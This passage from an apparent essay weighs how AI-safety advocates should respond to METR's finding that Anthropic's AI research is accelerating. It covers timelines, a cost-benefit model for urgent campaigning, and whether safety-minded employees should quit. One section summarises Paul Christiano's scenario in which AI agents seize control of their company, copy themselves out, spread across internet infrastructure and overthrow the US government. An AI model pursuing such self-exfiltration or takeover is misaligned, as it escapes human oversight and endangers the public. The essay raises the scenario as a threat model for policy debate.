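3. Lobbying companies or governments could bring this about.
4. Most of these people's current work is unlikely to pay off that soon, so they should probably switch.

Someone can accept the first step and still reject the last.

### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

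The main measurement came from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower estimate, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

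Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, because it might help other developers. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

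METR's conclusion covered only well-specified tasks, those with clear criteria for success. AP (2026) omitted this limit when it summarized the conclusion in one sentence, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The limit matters because a company could get much faster at tasks it can score automatically without getting much faster at choosing which research is worth doing.

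Jurkovic gets from a speed to a date by citing the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that AI research in the *AI 2027* scenario doesn't reach its current speed-up until about March 2027. That comparison gives a date for superintelligence only if the rest of the scenario also unfolds roughly as written. Mowshowitz warns that a small error in estimating how fast progress is accelerating can move the predicted date a long way.

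Jurkovic's forecasts have changed a lot too. In February 2026, between the two posts, Jurkovic moved the median forecast for AGI to the end of 2029, explaining in a note on *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that the predictions for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish". METR's report was the main reason the median moved back to the end of 2027 nine months later. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a person who changed careers after each revision would have got little done.

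*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lists Jurkovic among the contributors to an assessment METR published a week after the post. Jurkovic probably understands these measurements unusually well, but the post doesn't independently confirm them.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

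Well-informed people still disagree about how soon AI could surpass human experts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil estimated the chance that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, put it at around 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both thought even the lower figure was high enough that the world needs a realistic plan.

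METR's report makes short timelines much more believable. A median estimate of early 2028 is reasonable, but it is too uncertain to treat as a fact that everyone else must plan around.

### From a forecast to a deadline

Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gave Patel a warning that explains why someone might think action can't wait until 2028. In his scenario, a swarm of AI agents takes control of the leading AI company it runs in, copies itself outside it, spreads until billions of copies run the internet's infrastructure, and then overthrows the American government (summarised in Häggström, 2026, *Timelines are getting crazy short*). This resembles a much larger version of the Hugging Face break-in.

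Christiano stressed that his estimate of 6 to 12 months was highly uncertain. He also worried that the companies' weak security would let rival states steal their models and research. He therefore wanted the companies to pause some kinds of algorithmic progress (improvements in how they build and train AI) until their security was much better. This request is more specific than "stop AI", and a company could grant part of it without waiting for a legislature.

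The danger in this scenario comes from agents working inside a company before it releases anything. A law that takes effect when companies start selling a superintelligent product would therefore come too late. This is the best reason for setting the deadline for action well before the forecast date.

Jurkovic's second step still requires that superintelligence arrive soon, that the leading company fail to make it safe, and that action taken after the next year be too late. If someone gives these chances of 50%, 60% and 50%, each assuming the ones before it, the chance that everything depends on the next year is 15%. A more worried person might say 70%, 80% and 70%, which comes to 39%. Both figures are well below the chance that superintelligence arrives soon, which people often quote as if it were the chance that the window is short.

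A pause within the window might not be enough either. Lifland thinks the necessary slowdown would last far longer than America's lead over China, so the pause would have to lead to an international agreement. If it didn't, the companies would face much the same danger a few months later.

### What a push could change within a year

Jurkovic's most concrete suggestion is California, where Jurkovic counted only 15 full-time staff working on AI safety legislation. That number surprised Moses so much that he looked into joining them. The resulting *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) shows that the state has few ways to act quickly. New laws there usually take effect the following January. Anything faster needs an urgency clause (which requires a two-thirds vote), inclusion in the budget, an executive order or emergency powers.

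Moses thinks this is difficult but possible, and hopes for a law on emergency shutdowns once Xavier Becerra takes office as governor. The first commenter on the post doubted that safety requirements would help. He expected them to act as a speed bump, and thought it was necessary to slow the training of new models instead. Campaigners could therefore win a law in time, but one that regulates the wrong thing.

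*We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026) set out a plan to make 50 calls to state legislators by 1 December, 818 by 1 February and 23,552 by 1 May 2027. The campaign set these targets after state officials received recommendations on 18 November that included a cap on AI improving itself. It chose May because it considered superintelligence almost certain not to arrive before then.

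This short-window appeal gives people a task anyone can do in a few minutes, which research on fear appeals suggests should help. But the target is far too precise. It comes from a general model of messaging campaigns, adjusted for a state of about 40 million people, and nobody knows whether 5,000 calls would be enough or 100,000 too few. If volunteers reach the target and no law follows, the organisers will have to explain why.

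The best available estimate of what all such efforts might achieve comes from a panel of forecasters at the Swift Centre, whose results Oscar describes in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. TED-AI, or top-expert-dominating AI, is the AI Futures Project's definition of AGI. The forecasters gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind, voluntary or compulsory, would delay TED-AI by a year or more. They thought states were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing, but less able to cause a long delay.

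The panel was divided even about a one-month delay through government-mandated pacing. Four forecasters put the chance at 25% to 30%, and four at 55% to 70%. The lower group tended to have the shortest timelines, presumably because a government has less chance to act if the technology arrives sooner. This is a problem for Jurkovic's argument, because a shorter window makes it more important to act within it but also limits what people can get done.

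These forecasts give the chance that pacing will happen, but not how much another hundred advocates would change that chance. A push might raise the 19% to 20% or to 30%, and the argument for switching depends heavily on which.

### A small model

A simple calculation can show where the disagreement lies. Let *p* be the chance that the window really is short, so that the outcome depends on what people do in the next year. If it is short, an all-out push raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by *a* percentage points. If it isn't, the push lowers that chance by *c* points, because it has used up trust and worn out people whom a later campaign would need. The push is worthwhile when

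*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *c*,

which is the same as requiring *p* to be greater than *c* ÷ (*a* + *c*).

With a gain of 4 points and a cost of 1, the threshold is 20%. At a *p* of 30%, the expected gain is 1.2 points and the expected cost is 0.7, so the push is worthwhile. If the cost is also 4 points, the threshold rises to 50%. At the same *p*, the expected cost is then 2.8 points, and the push does more harm than good.

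| Gain if the window is short (*a*) | Cost if it is not (*c*) | The push is worthwhile if *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *a* or *c*, and the earlier evidence on false alarms and burnout shows only that *c* could be anything from slight to serious. But the threshold depends only on their ratio, so someone who can't estimate how many points a push would gain may still be able to judge whether the gain is closer to four times the loss or equal to it.

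How bad extinction is does not affect the threshold, because *a* and *c* both measure changes in the chance of extinction and so increase equally with its badness. If superintelligence arrives in 2035, extinction is at stake then too, and a movement that has lost its credibility and its best people will be less able to prevent it. Someone who argues from the badness of extinction to a threshold close to zero must therefore also think that a failed push would do almost no lasting damage.

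Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, makes a strong case for acting on a low probability. He argues that the deadline for a global treaty should be the year by which there is a 10% chance of AGI, rather than the usual 50%, and in January 2026 he thought that year had already come. In the model, a 10% threshold is right if the gain is at least nine times the cost. With that threshold, about nine in ten deadlines will pass without AGI even if the forecasts are perfectly accurate.

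Repeated misses raise the threshold. Suppose each missed alarm leaves 80% of the audience's previous response, and *c* now covers only exhausted people and neglected work, so that lost trust isn't counted twice. After three misses, about 51% of the response remains, so a push that would once have gained 4 points gains about 2. With *c* at 1, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. If each miss leaves 95% of the response, the threshold rises only to 23%, but if each leaves half, it rises to 67%.

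At 80%, three false alarms raise the threshold by 13 percentage points. If a failed push does 4 units of damage instead of 1, the threshold rises by 30 points, which equals the gap between Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50%. Their figures are for AI before 2029, so their estimates for a one-year window may well be lower. Advocates constantly argue about *p*, but two people who agree on it can easily reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the damage a failed push would do.

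The gain also deserves more scrutiny than it gets, partly because it depends on *p*. If takeover is six months away and a law needs a two-thirds vote and then court approval, a push for that law may achieve almost nothing. The case for a push is strongest when the window is too short for slow work but long enough for a campaign to finish, perhaps one to three years. Evidence that takeover is six months away rather than two years away is cause for more alarm, but it can weaken the case for lobbying a legislature and strengthen the case for lobbying a company.

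Finally, acting on a short window could do no harm in the long term, or could even help. One researcher who thinks most people should focus on short timelines expects such work to remain useful if the technology takes longer, and generally to cause little harm. He finds that work designed for long timelines adapts less well to short ones. His view seems right for briefing legislators or placing independent evaluators inside companies, but it is much less convincing for an advocate who drops out of university or an organisation that tells the public the world has until May.

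### Why a mix is usually better

In the model, the whole movement is one person who must choose between pushing and not pushing. In practice, hundreds of people can do different things, and the first few on a job usually achieve more than the last few. If only 15 people work on AI safety legislation in California, another 15 could meet legislators nobody has briefed, but another 500 would mostly be trying to meet the same legislators.

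A second calculation shows how much the chance of a short window matters. It divides 100 people between fast work, which produces results within a year, and slow work, which produces them later. Results grow with the square root of the number of people, so it takes four times as many people to achieve twice as much. Fast work in a short window is worth twice as much as slow work in a longer one. The best division puts about 42 people on fast work if the chance of a short window is 30%, and about 64 if it is 40%.

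If results instead grew in proportion to the number of people, the best plan would put nobody on fast work at a 30% chance of a short window and everybody on it at 40%. Forecasts in this field easily move by ten percentage points in a few months, so a movement that followed this rule would keep abandoning half-finished projects. With diminishing returns, a mix of fast and slower work is best, and being wrong about the date does less harm.

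Campaigns don't always have diminishing returns, though. A bill that needs two-thirds of the votes achieves nothing that year if it gets 60%, and a protest may go unnoticed until it reaches a certain size. It therefore makes sense to concentrate people on a campaign for a few months when it is close to such a threshold, such as when a particular bill nearly has the votes. This doesn't justify a general instruction to switch to a campaign before anyone has counted the likely votes.

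Whether to stake more or less on a short window also depends on what people are already doing. Tsvi argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that efforts to reduce existential risk already favour plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. A reader commenting on *Consider chilling out in 2028* quoted an explanation of how this can happen even if everyone's forecast is correct. Each funder pays for the few projects at the top of the same list, nobody checks the total, and a project that would help in 30 years but not in 10 gets no money.

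Jurkovic thinks the field does too little work that will be useful within a year. This complaint is compatible with Tsvi's, because a five-year research project is too slow for Jurkovic and too hurried for Tsvi. Most people in the field may be doing work that assumes superintelligence is neither imminent nor distant, leaving too few to prepare for either possibility.

Other advocates already wanted to move resources before METR's report came out. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, argued in 2025 that the field was producing more policy research than its few advocates could use. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, has also argued for putting more into advocacy. An argument based on neglect is more robust than one based on a date, because if there are too few advocates for the existing research, recruiting more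 is worthwhile whether superintelligence comes in 2028 or 2038. But a shortage of advocates justifies moving people only while it lasts.

If urgent advocacy succeeded in slowing AI development, slower work would become more valuable too. Oscar estimates that allowing for the chance of pacing might raise the probability that top-expert AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028 from about 20% to about 40%. That would roughly double the value of work that produces results after that date. A pause also helps only if people use the time. If every alignment researcher and treaty specialist had left to lobby for it, nobody would be ready to do the work it was meant to allow.

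### Plans that survive a wrong date

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing a short or long timeline and acting as if it were true. He points out that even Kokotajlo, famous for expecting AI soon, had a broad forecast before the November update. That forecast put the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to take over the world or double the pace of technological progress) arriving in the current presidential term at 28%, with 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after, and 24% for later.

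A strategy that relies on today's politicians is of little use in 2035. By then the public may also feel differently about AI, and many people may have lost their jobs to it. Ord therefore defends slow projects such as founding organisations and writing books. A book with a one-in-five chance of appearing too late keeps 80% of its expected value. After METR's report, many people would put that chance well above one in five. The reasoning still holds, but the book has to be better to justify the time.

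Ord also thinks professionals in the field already hedge strongly against advanced AI arriving early. One reader disagreed, saying they had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if time was short. Researchers could answer that criticism without changing careers by stating what they would publish or recommend if they had to stop in six months.

Mowshowitz rejects plans that work only if the decisive events come early or only if they come late. He has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027, so he thinks the world needs more time. An organisation could apply his test to its budget by asking what it will have achieved if the crisis comes next year, and whether it will still be able to pay its staff if the crisis doesn't come for five years.

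Lifland's proposal does better on this test than a demand for a pause alone, because it includes a fallback. If talks with China failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. The fallback is at least an answer to the question critics of a pause ask most often, which is what happens if China refuses.

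Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, favours requests that don't depend on a date. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, companies shouldn't build it, whether they could do so in one year or in twenty. This argument would still hold if 2027 passed uneventfully. But it gives listeners less reason to act this month, so campaigners who use it need another source of urgency, such as a vote.

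Holden Karnofsky, who has directed a great deal of philanthropic money towards AI safety, suggested another answer in 2021. He ended a series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action. He wanted readers to do what was already clearly useful and otherwise prepare to act when the time came, by learning, building skills and looking after themselves, rather than rush into doing something and then move on.

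That advice suited 2021, when few people knew what to ask governments for. But a vigilant person can always find a reason to wait a little longer. Anyone who followed the advice should be able to say what they were waiting for, and it is hard to think what would count if AI speeding up AI research inside a leading company doesn't. November 2026 is a good time for them to use the position they have built.

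### Should worried employees quit?

The dispute is most personal for people who work at AI companies. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies. A few weeks later Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, criticised the wider strategy he thought such calls were part of, which he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

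Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA. Under it, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect their rivals to carry on. Their employees should quit even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than its competitors. Countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others keep racing. Alexander objects that this strategy has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

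Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts it will happen. He therefore wants to protect Plan C, his name for everything else. In the version he defends, companies that care about alignment stay ahead of those that don't. When AI is about to become really dangerous, they pause together, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before the less careful companies catch up. If the careful people have all resigned by then, nobody will be able to do this.

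The Swift Centre's forecast gives Alexander's premise some support. If pacing has only a 19% chance of delaying top-expert AI by a year, advocates must care what happens inside the companies in the other 81% of cases. Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable kinds of quitting and campaigning to help both plans, and thinks the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to.

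Mowshowitz also thinks it obvious that resigning and raising the alarm works. Coxon's resignation certainly won attention, but probably in part because colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed the warning. If they had all left a year earlier, no colleagues inside the company could have confirmed the warning. The episode therefore supports some people resigning publicly while others stay and speak freely, rather than everyone doing the same thing.

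The case for leaving is stronger for people who make models more capable than for those who test or secure them, because making models more capable brings the danger closer. It is also stronger for someone whose employer ignores or silences them. Influence is an easy excuse for keeping a well-paid job, so an employee who stays for that reason should decide in advance what the company would have to do to make them leave. But resigning is hard to reverse, and someone who quits over a forecast for 2027 can't easily return to a position of influence in 2030.

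In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He learned from Alexander to prefer methods that would make the world better if everyone used them, and he thinks Plan C fails that test. Each company can tell itself that it is the good one and must therefore get ahead, and if they all reason this way, they will race. Buterin thinks the plan amounts to the same thing as the crude nationalist case for building AI as fast as possible, though its tone is far more thoughtful.

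Alexander replied that his first choice was for everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause, and his second was for the most safety-minded companies to arrange one among themselves. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him accepting that the companies might fail. That is a large concession, because without such a pause Plan C is still a race, although one with a better leader.

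Better forecasts would settle only part of this argument. Mowshowitz also argues for leaving because people shouldn't help build something that might kill everyone. An employee who agrees with him has reason to resign whether the window is one year or twenty, and even if resigning changes nothing.
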